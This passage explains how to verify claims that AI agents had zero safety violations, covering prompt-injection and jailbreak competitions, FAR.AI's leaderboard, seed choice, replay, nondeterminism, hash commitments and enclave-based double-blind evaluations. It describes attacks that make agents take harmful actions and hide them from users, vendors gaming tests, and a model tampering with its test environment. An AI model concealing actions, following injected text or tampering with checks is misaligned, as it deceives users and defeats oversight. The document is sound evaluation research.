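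In the indirect competition, an attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action, such as marking an important email as read, and concealed this in its reply to the user. A program checked the action by comparing the agent's commands with the target. A language model then scored the reply on up to three criteria, and the attack had to pass all of them. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

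The second condition makes the published rates lower than a buyer might expect, because an attack counted as failed if the agent did the harmful thing and then told the user about it. By Dziemian and colleagues' figures, only about 24% of the harmful actions by Opus 4.5 also met the conditions on the reply, so its rate of harmful actions was nearer 2% than the published 0.5%. The 2% figure is the relevant one for a rule like the email vendor's, which applies whatever the agent says afterwards.

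The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the indirect competition, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, but the published rates divide successes by all attempts, including those that nobody judged. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%. They divide by user sessions, and a session can apparently contain several attempts.

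Other design choices raised or lowered the indirect competition's rates. The attackers could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much. Dziemian and colleagues also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models, so the rates describe bare models rather than products. But attackers had only one turn to succeed, and the organisers ran each attack only once, so an attack that works 30% of the time would usually have failed.

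### What happened when the organisers reused the attacks

After a competition, the organisers can test other models with the attacks that worked. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to select 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models violated their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most were close to 100% with ten.

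Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 competition models and two others. Success depended strongly on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry: attacks on robust models tend to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round.

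A model can score very well on a large collection of real attacks if most of them originally succeeded against weaker models. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks worked against Opus 4.5, but only 44 of the 2,679 had originally succeeded against it. The number of reused attacks is a poor measure of how hard a test is. A vendor that reports zero successes against such a collection should say which models the attacks had succeeded against before, and whether any of those models was as robust as its own.

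### Why effort matters as much as the number of attempts

The zero-event formula assumes independent attempts. But people who attack an AI system learn from their failures, copy what works and give up when they get bored, so their attempts are neither independent nor a random sample.

Suppose nobody can break an assistant in fewer than 50 tries, but one in ten people who make 500 tries will succeed. If 6,000 attempts come from 2,000 people sending three emails each, all of them will fail, but if they come from 12 people making 500 attempts each, there is a 72% chance that at least one person succeeds.

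The indirect competition shows several signs of this kind of learning. For some models, successes began to climb faster after several thousand attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, all nine models would have looked somewhat safer. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the headcount of 464 overstates how many people made a sustained effort.

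Organisers can influence how participants spread their effort. In the indirect competition, each participant saw the models under random false names, and the default model was effectively random. This made it harder to favour or avoid a particular company, which matters because Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, but some of the effort was still uneven, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

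Rates from an open competition are therefore better for comparing models that faced the same crowd than for predicting how often real attacks will succeed. A zero is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the system is strong or that nobody tried hard enough. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, about work at AISI, Davies reported that every frontier model was eventually jailbroken, although the attacks had become much harder to find. The useful measure for such systems is how much work it takes to break them.

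### FAR.AI's leaderboard: a zero expressed as a cost

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tries to answer that question in dollars. Its leaderboard, launched in July 2026, covers jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to help with requests its safeguards should block. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 attacks on each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random from known components, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

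The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five areas. To save money, they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area and kept it if it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then ran those that worked on at least half of them on the full set of 72.

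| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These zeros count universal jailbreaks, not violations. An attack that drew harmful answers to three of the first eight requests in an area went no further in that area, so a model could give many harmful answers and still have no recorded universal jailbreak.

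The $14,200 figure comes from the zero-event formula. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be about 3 in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need to try about 333 candidates on average to find one that works. The cost is that number multiplied by the number of test requests per candidate and the price per request.

This dollar figure is more useful to a buyer than a bare zero, because the buyer can compare it with what a successful attack would be worth. A curious amateur is unlikely to spend $14,200, but a criminal group might. However, the figure depends on FAR.AI's own effort as well as on the models. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 random attacks on the same models and again found none that worked, the figure would have been about $142,000. It is also a bound on the average cost, so some attackers would spend much less.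 With 3 working attacks per 1,000, about a quarter of attackers would find one within the first 100 candidates.

The published figure is also rather coarse. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for both models and every area, even for an attacker who skips the cheap first stage, yet skipping that stage made Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro several times more expensive to break. The figure looks like an upper limit set by the method rather than a cost calculated for each model.

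The zeros are also weaker than they look because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. People who learn from feedback attack in much the same way. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

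Second, the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers found. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. This may partly explain why none of the four models in the table had a universal jailbreak in biology, but it cannot fully explain it, because the older Grok 4.3 had ten.

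Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the ranking of the models, which is probably right given how far apart the models are. But when they checked 200 responses from two older models that were hard to break, their final review found no successes, so nobody knows how often the judge misses a success against a well-defended model. That miss rate matters most when verifying a claim of zero violations.

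### What an organiser should publish

Most of the doubts about these challenges concern facts that the organiser already has or could easily record.

| What to publish | What it should include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Separate counts for attempts that the system processed, skipped or never received | Only processed attempts count towards the bound |
| Participants | How many took part, and how many attempts each made | Three tries each by 2,000 people test something different from 500 tries each by 12 |
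| Incentives | The prizes, what earned them and when they changed | A small prize may not attract skilled people |
| Feedback | What attackers saw after a failure, and how soon | Without feedback, attackers can hardly improve |
| Configuration changes | Dates of restarts, new models and new settings, with the attempts before and after each | One total may combine results for different systems |
| Stopping rule | When the challenge would end, and whether the count could restart | A clean run can be picked out of a longer record |
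| Disputed judgments | How many there were, who decided them and how many verdicts changed | One changed verdict can turn a zero into a one |

Changes during a challenge can affect the results in either direction. HackMyClaw's restarts reduced Fiu's habit of skipping emails, while the longer gap between checks put more emails into each batch. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 model late in the 2025 competition. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3, presumably because the attackers had already practiced for weeks on other models.

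The zero-event formula still holds if an organiser counts from the very first attempt and stops at any moment before the first success. A record that is clean after 6,000 attempts was also clean after every smaller number, so choosing when to stop gives the organiser no extra chance to mislead. The formula fails if the organiser can restart the count after a success. An agent that breaks its rule once in 100 attempts will eventually produce a run of 500 clean attempts, on average after about 15,000 attempts. Restarting can be legitimate if the vendor has fixed a flaw, but readers then need to know how many restarts there were.

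Organisers have another reason to fix the end of a challenge in advance, which is that attackers learn. Successes may become more likely as the challenge goes on, so an organiser could keep the count at zero by closing it when attacks start to come close. hackmyclaw gave no end date. It promised the whole prize to the first person to succeed, which is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone can break an assistant, but not how often attacks succeed.

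Appeals are a useful check on the judge, because participants with money at stake have a reason to contest a wrong rejection. But they need to see what the agent did, and HackMyClaw's participants could not. Rechecking disputed cases can change a result. When FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human reviewers, the two disagreed on 84 of 600 responses. Reviewers looked at those 84 again without knowing the earlier verdicts and changed 18 of the human labels. Five of those changes concerned GPT-5.5, one of the two older models that were hard to break, and reduced its count of successful attacks from five in 100 responses to zero.

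## Random seeds and replay: MLPerf and a Kaggle agent-security contest

Publishing the seed makes a test easier to repeat. But the seed also determines which items the system is tested on, so it matters who chose it and when.

Suppose an organiser tests the email agent on 500 emails drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, and that 100 emails in the pool would make the agent send a file outside the company every time. The violation rate across the pool is 1%, and a random sample contains five of the dangerous emails on average. Only about one seed in 173 gives a sample with none of them, but a vendor who is allowed to choose the seed can easily find one. The vendor runs the agent once on the whole pool, records the 100 failures, and has a program draw one sample for each of a thousand seeds. About six of those samples will contain none of the dangerous emails, and the program can identify them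 without running the agent again.

The vendor then publishes one of those six seeds, and everyone who repeats the test gets 0 violations in 500. The zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 0.6%, below the true rate of 1%, because it assumes that nobody picked the sample for its result. If the organiser had drawn the seed after receiving the agent, the same agent would have had a 0.6% chance of a clean score.

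### How MLPerf sets its seeds

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark of how fast computer systems run trained AI models. The industry consortium MLCommons organises it, and chip makers and cloud companies submit results. In a speed test, as in a safety test, a company that knows the exact requests in advance can tune its system to them.

Every MLPerf entrant uses the same program, LoadGen, which they may not modify, to send requests to the system and log what happens. LoadGen picks the test items with a standard published random number generator, the Mersenne Twister, and a fixed seed shared by all entrants, so that no entrant gets an easier draw than another. According to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), which describes the version for phones, random selection also prevents unrealistic optimisation for a particular data set.

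Under MLPerf's submission rules as of May 2024, a working-group chair gives entrants the seed on a Friday, and results are due the following Friday. A copy of MLCommons' project page on Ecosyste.ms mentions a "seed release" for the round that closed in February 2025, so the practice continued after that.

A week leaves little time to redesign a chip or rewrite the software that runs on it, but an AI agent's behaviour can change with one new line of instructions. With a week's notice, the email vendor could find the five or so dangerous emails in the sample and add a special instruction for each. The agent would pass, and the other 95 dangerous emails in the pool would still work against it.

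MLPerf has two defences against this kind of tuning. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says the rules prohibit optimisations based on the official seed. It also describes an alternate-seed test, which measures performance again with different seeds. A system tuned to the official seed should do worse on this test. Similarly, the patched email agent would have a 0.7% chance of a clean score on a fresh sample of 500.

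The alternate-seed test has not covered every model. The 2024 rules, which call it TEST05, required it for six older models, such as image classifiers and the early language model BERT, and required a different test for the much larger Llama 2 70B. For the 2026 round, MLCommons (2026) introduced two compliance tests for the language model GPT-OSS 120B. One checks that answers stay accurate while LoadGen measures speed, and the other checks that their length stays within 10% of a reference, but neither tests the seed. MLCommons still requires compliance testing, and *Submission Generation*, its current instructions for entrants, still lists the logs among the files to submit.

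A system could score well on speed by returning quick, worthless answers, so MLPerf compares a random selection of answers from the speed run with answers from a separate accuracy run. An email agent could similarly avoid violations by refusing every request. An organiser can detect this by mixing ordinary tasks into the safety test and reporting how many the agent completed.

MLPerf's accuracy run also doesn't depend on which samples are drawn, because LoadGen goes through the entire data set. If the organiser of the email test can carry out 10,000 runs, it can likewise test every email and needs no seed to choose them.

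### How competitors check each other's results

Entrants run the compliance tests themselves and submit the logs. The main safeguard is that competitors then read them. Under the 2024 rules, each entrant must review at least one other submission, and the organisers pair entrants with similar numbers of results. Objections and any audit results are due a week after the submission deadline. An objection must cite the rule and the offending lines of code. If the committee can't reach a consensus, the entrants vote, and they may vote on objections to their own work. The stated reason is that competitors also sit on the committee.

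The public can see the code and results only once they are published. Any MLCommons member can still object to a published result if correcting it would lower the score by more than 5%. If the objection passes an initial screening, an investigator without a conflict of interest writes a short report on it.

In the first round, in 2019, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the division where everyone runs the same models. MLCommons published 166 of those results. Some entrants had missed accuracy targets or time limits, and others had misread the rules. Automatic checks found many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to go through the submissions by hand.

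That is more than one issue for every five results, even though the companies knew their rivals would read the logs. A vendor who expects no such review presumably makes at least as many mistakes, so an unreviewed claim of zero violations deserves some doubt even if the vendor is honest. MLPerf still uses peer review. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* reports that the company's results for the September 2026 round passed it, and links to instructions for reproducing them.

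### The replay rule in the Kaggle contest

Logs are only useful if they are genuine. In a 2026 Kaggle contest, entrants wrote programs that searched for ways to make an AI agent break its rules, and the organisers reran the cases these programs found instead of relying on the entrants' logs. According to the documentation for JED, the contest's software kit, an entrant's program returns a list of cases, each containing what is needed to run it again. The evaluator discards any trace (the kit's word for a transcript) that comes with a case. It then runs the case itself, records a new trace, applies its own programmed checks for violations and scores only what happened in the replay.

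An entrant therefore gains nothing by forging a record or exaggerating what an attack achieved. The kit also gives its agent simulated tools, such as a mailbox and a file system, and loads their contents from stored files, so a replay doesn't depend on whether a website has changed since the entrant found the case.

The same rule would help check a vendor's claim of zero violations. An outsider would ignore the vendor's transcripts and verdicts, run the agent on the same inputs and judge the results. But the rule would work differently in two ways, because a vendor wants to prove that no violations occurred, while contest entrants want to prove that some did.

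Checking a claim of zero violations takes more replaying than checking a claimed violation, which needs only one case that works. All 500 of the vendor's attempts must be clean, and any of the records could be false. If the vendor had recorded ten violations as clean, an outsider who replayed 50 attempts chosen at random would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. With 100 replays, the chance would be about 90%.

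The other is what to do when a violation doesn't recur. Suppose a certain email makes the agent leak a file 30% of the time. If it leaked the file during the challenge, a single replay would show no leak 70% of the time. The case would then score nothing under the Kaggle rule, which is reasonable in a contest that rewards dependable attacks. But under the same rule, the vendor could erase most of its intermittent violations by replaying each one once. When testing a claim of zero violations, a violation in the original run should count whether or not it recurs, and so should a new one in a replay.

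### Why a seed does not fix what a language model writes

The seed that chooses the test items does not control how the system responds. NVIDIA's documentation for a load-testing tool compares the seed to a deck of cards that is always in the same order, dealt to players who play at different speeds. Several things can make a language model respond differently to the same input:

- **Sampling.** A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. A second seed can fix those picks if the provider lets users set it. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so there is no random pick to fix.
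- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference of this kind can change which one comes out on top.
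- **Batching.** A provider's server processes requests from many users in groups, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The text one user receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
- **Model updates.** A provider can change a model without changing its name. For this reason, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, recorded the time of each run as well as the name of the hosted model.
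- **Live tools.** An agent that searches the web on Monday and again on Friday may find different pages, and may then do different things even if the model is identical.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that output varies at temperature zero mainly because the server processes requests in groups whose size changes with its load. For the same group of requests, the standard calculations used to generate text give the same result every time. The paper therefore considers it mostly wrong to attribute the variation, as is common, to a chip's many cores finishing their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order.

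To measure the effect, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight with "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical.

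The difference is harmless for a question about a physicist's birthplace, but it matters when an agent is choosing between opening an attachment and asking the user first, because everything it does afterwards depends on that choice. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, found that identical requests at temperature zero led to different actions, even on a model its researchers ran themselves. The hosted models in the study offered no way to set a seed or a temperature.

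The variation can be large enough to affect published scores. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings meant to make them deterministic. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. The paper also calculated the best and worst possible scores by taking each question's best or worst answer across the ten runs, and these differed by up to 70%. The worst possible score is the closer parallel to a safety test, because a leak in any one of the ten runs counts as a violation.

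*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes experiments with dozens of combinations of hardware and software, nearly all of which gave results identical to the last bit as long as the settings stayed the same. Changing the setup often changed the output, but in a consistent way. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that the batch size and the number and version of graphics processors can alter a model's responses. The effect was strongest in models that reason at length, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

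Exact repetition is possible, but it slows processing. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, its method increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% and letting users set a seed for each request, so that even randomly sampled text can repeat exactly. That slowdown would matter little in a test of 500 attempts. The vendor would be testing a configuration that differs from the one customers use only in its rounding.

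An outsider can expect exact agreement from some parts of a test and not from others:

| Part of the test | Can it repeat exactly? | What an outsider should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the items | Yes, with the same pool, generator and seed | The same list |
| Judging stored transcripts with a fixed program | Yes | The same verdicts |
| Running a model on fixed hardware, software and settings | Nearly always | The same text |
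| Running a hosted model | Rarely | A similar number of violations |
| Using live websites | No | Different pages, unless the organiser saved copies |

If someone repeats the judging and gets a different count, there is a mistake somewhere, unless the count comes from a hosted model, in which case the difference may be due to chance.

### What to ask for

The organiser should draw the seed after the vendor has frozen the system, which the vendor can prove by publishing a hash of it. The organiser also needs a way to show that it did not choose a convenient seed itself. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a proposal for a network in which strangers run AI models on one another's computers, has a method that organisers could borrow. The network has to pick some finished jobs for auditing without letting anyone influence the choice. It waits until the deadline for logging jobs has passed,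 takes a random number that a public source publishes only afterwards, and selects a job if

hash(job receipt, public random number) / 2^256 < audit rate.

The rule treats the hash as a number between 0 and 2^256, so the left side is effectively a random fraction between 0 and 1. With an audit rate of 0.1, the rule selects about one job in ten. Nobody can predict the selection before the deadline, and anyone can check it afterwards. An organiser could derive the seed for the test items from such a public number and use the same rule to decide which attempts to replay.

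Even a seed that nobody chose can produce a lucky sample. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 emails make the agent leak a file, a rate of 0.2%. A fair random sample of 500 misses all 20 about 36% of the time. If seed 7 happens to give such a sample, the agent scores 0 in 500, and every repetition with that seed on fixed equipment will produce identical replies and the same score. A hundred such repetitions would confirm that the vendor reported the run correctly, but they would provide no further evidence about the other 9,500 emails.

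The vendor should therefore report every seed it tried. With this agent, a vendor that tries ten seeds has a 99% chance of at least one clean score. If it announces only that score, readers can't tell whether it tried ten seeds or tried one and got lucky.

The organiser should also use several fresh seeds. Five fresh samples of 500 would all miss the 20 dangerous emails only 0.6% of the time. A single sample of 2,500 does slightly better, at 0.3%, because it never draws the same email twice. If the organiser only wants to cover more of the pool, one large sample is enough.

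Fresh seeds are more important for the randomness in the agent's own behaviour. Suppose an agent leaks a file in one run out of ten. Ten runs with the same seed on fixed equipment repeat a single run, so there is a 90% chance that all ten are clean, compared with 35% for ten runs with different seeds. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, gave each run a new seed for this reason. It also tested its simulated environment by feeding it the same actions under five different seeds. The records matched except for timestamps, so differences between runs came from the agent rather than the environment.

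If a hosted model can't reproduce its outputs exactly, the vendor and the outsider should agree in advance how much difference they will accept. Suppose the vendor reports 0 violations in 500 emails, and an outsider runs the agent on the same emails and finds k violations. If nothing changed between the two runs, an email that produced a violation in only one of them was equally likely to do so in either. The chance that all k violations occurred in the outsider's run is therefore 1/2^k, about 6% for four emails and 3% for five. By the usual 5% standard, up to four violations would be compatible with an honest report of zero, and five or more would need an explanation.

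This tolerance applies only when checking whether the vendor reported its run correctly. If the claim is that the agent never sends files out without approval, a single violation in the outsider's run refutes it.

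## Hashes and protected hardware: Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

If the organiser of the email test draws the seed only after the vendor has frozen its agent, outsiders need some way to check that the agent really was frozen. A commitment lets them do so:

1. The vendor puts everything that makes up the agent into one file and stops changing it.
2. It adds a long random value, called a salt, and keeps the salt secret for now.
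3. It computes the hash of the file and the salt together.
4. It publishes the hash in a place that records the date and that the vendor can't edit later, such as a public log.
5. The organiser draws the seed and runs the test.
6. The vendor reveals the file and the salt, either to everyone or, if the file is confidential, to an auditor.
7. Whoever receives them computes the hash again and checks that it matches the published one.

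The salt matters when the content is easy to guess. Suppose a judge commits to the number of violations it found in 500 attempts. There are only 501 possible numbers, so anyone could hash them all in well under a second and find the match. With a random 128-bit salt, they would have to try each number with 2^128 possible salts, which no computer can do. A whole file of 500 emails is too hard to guess even without a salt, but if the organiser hashes each email separately and unsalted, a vendor that has obtained one email can check whether it is in the test.

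Separate hashes are still useful because they let the organiser reveal some items and keep the rest hidden. The usual method is a Merkle tree, one of the building blocks that Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *TensorCommitments*. The organiser hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left, and publishes that final hash. For 500 emails, the pairing takes nine rounds. To prove later that an email was in the test, the organiser reveals that email, its salt and nine other hashes.

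A vendor can also cheat by publishing hashes of several versions of its agent and revealing only the version that did best. The organiser should therefore accept only one hash from each entrant and publish the full list of hashes.

### What to hash

A commitment covers only what went into the hash, and a safety result depends on much more than the model.

| What to hash | When | What could otherwise happen |
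|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or the exact version | Before the test | The vendor substitutes a more cautious model |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and filters | Before the test | The vendor adds a line that forbids all attachments |
| Tools and their settings | Before the test | The vendor disables the tool that sends files |
| Test items | Before the vendor submits the agent | The organiser drops emails that the agent failed |
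| Test code | Before the test | Someone edits it to count crashes as clean attempts |
| Judge, including its instructions | Before the test | The definition of a violation narrows once the results are in |
| Logs | During each attempt | Someone deletes an attempt that went badly |

Logs need more care than the other files because they grow during the test. A single hash at the end would not show whether someone had edited the log beforehand. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing attempt 212 changes every later hash. This works only if someone other than the vendor receives the hashes during the test, since otherwise the vendor could alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain.

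Even a complete set of hashes does not show that the hashed files produced the result. The vendor could commit to the agent it sells, run the test on a more cautious one, and later reveal the committed file, which would match its hash. An outsider who had the file could catch this by rerunning the test, but vendors of closed models rarely hand over the weights. If a model is available only over the internet, an outsider can't hash it at all. They can only send it text and read the replies, and the vendor chooses any version name that comes with a reply.

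### How attestation works

One way to close this gap is to run the test on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for safety tests around such hardware:

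1. The enclave starts from a published software package, and the chip hashes the package as it loads.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation that contains the hash of the software and the enclave's public key.
3. The model's owner and the auditor each check the signature, and compare the hash with that of the software they expect.
4. The owner encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test items and the test code.
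5. The enclave decrypts and hashes all of this material, then runs the test.
6. The chip signs a second attestation, which lists the hashes of the model, the test code and the items together with the result. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

Unlike a commitment, the second attestation links particular files to a particular result. The design also guards against a vendor testing one system and selling another. The vendor later serves the model to customers from another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each customer receives a signed statement that ties the reply to the audited model and its score.

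Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Because the enclave had no graphics processor, it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor without an enclave. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but their prices ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) work out to about 48 times. The lower figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave.

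Neither multiple would rule out a test of 500 attempts. If each attempt took 1,000 tokens, the enclave would need about three days and cost $29. Memory was a bigger obstacle, because the model fitted only after Schnabl and colleagues compressed it by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The procedure can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A vendor that tested a compressed agent and sold the full one would still have to show that the result also applied to the full one.

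The design also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. A vendor can repeat the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so readers can choose which attestation to believe. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the secrets, and a flaw in any enclave could leak the model.

An attestation can also be valid despite tampering if the hash leaves out something that affects the run. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's security review of a system that summarises private messages inside enclaves so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can't read them. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had computed the hash, so an insider could have made it run other code without invalidating the attestation. In another, the attestation didn't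 show when it was made, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have kept reusing its attestation. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

The same mistake could easily occur in a safety challenge. If the email agent read its system prompt from a settings file that the hash didn't cover, the vendor could give it extra-cautious instructions for the test, and the attestation would look the same as the one for the agent on sale.

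### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its commercial models inside an enclave. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), calls the test double-blind because the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts.

Mutual privacy is meant to protect both the evaluator's prompts and the company's model weights. An evaluator who tests a closed model over the internet sends every prompt to the company, and the prompts may end up in later training data. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the company would then have to hand over weights that were very expensive to produce. According to the pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator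 is known to have received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. Companies can promise by contract not to keep the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that such promises have long kept test prompts confidential, but an outsider has no way to check them, and an honest company can still store data by accident.

The pilot consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, ran the first with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own private prompts, written to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation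 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated both runs.

| | Google DeepMind | The evaluator | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| The model's responses | No | Yes | No |
| Results | A confidential report from AVERI on its run | Yes | No |

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that only AVERI decrypted and graded the responses in its run, and that nobody published a score. AVERI took no payment for the work. The pilot tested a method, and without a published score it neither supports nor undermines any claim about how safe Gemini is.

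It is also not entirely clear which version of the benchmark AVERI used. The technical report links the prompts to version 1.0 and the criteria for a violation to version 1.4, without explaining how the two versions relate. Published hashes of both files would have let MLCommons determine which version AVERI used for each.

### What the hardware attested

An enclave alone protects one user from the computer's owner, but the pilot also had to protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with a standard puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares the balances and outputs only who is richer. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program before sending in a balance.

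A safety test is harder because each side also wants to hide some of its code. The company's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for scoring it may both contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides must approve before anything runs, but AVERI could approve code it had not read, knowing that the code could not pass the prompts to Google.

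The pilot fell short of this design in three ways, all of which the technical report acknowledges:

- Gemini relies on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or limit all of it to approved functions. It knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. They could read the source code, but they had to trust that the running version came from it.
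- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to break one. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model being tested. Because Google's own services checked the attestation and some of its code was closed to inspection, Google might have been able to break the enclave without the manufacturer's help.

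How much this weakens the pilot depends on the kind of leak. Prompts can leak by accident when a server stores them and someone later adds the stored text to a training set. The pilot protects well against that, because forging an attestation has to be deliberate. It protects less well against a company determined to cheat, and a sceptical outsider would want someone other than Google to do at least the verification.

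The technical report also doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to customers. A company could supply a more cautious version of its model for the test, and the enclave would run it correctly. To look for a switch, the evaluator could send a few hundred harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. Hosted models vary, so the answers would not match word for word, but a large difference in style or in the number of refusals would need explaining. Schnabl and colleagues' method of serving customers from an enclave would provide stronger evidence, but the company would have to change how it runs its product.

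Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia's measurements of its own chips. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. The pilot went well beyond its 2024 forerunner, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many, and the method has not yet been shown to work across a cluster.

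Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation might one day help test models for dangerous skills such as hacking. If a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This would require the enclave to keep hashing its software throughout the test, but the procedure they describe hashes each part only as it loads.

### Other ways to tie a result to a run

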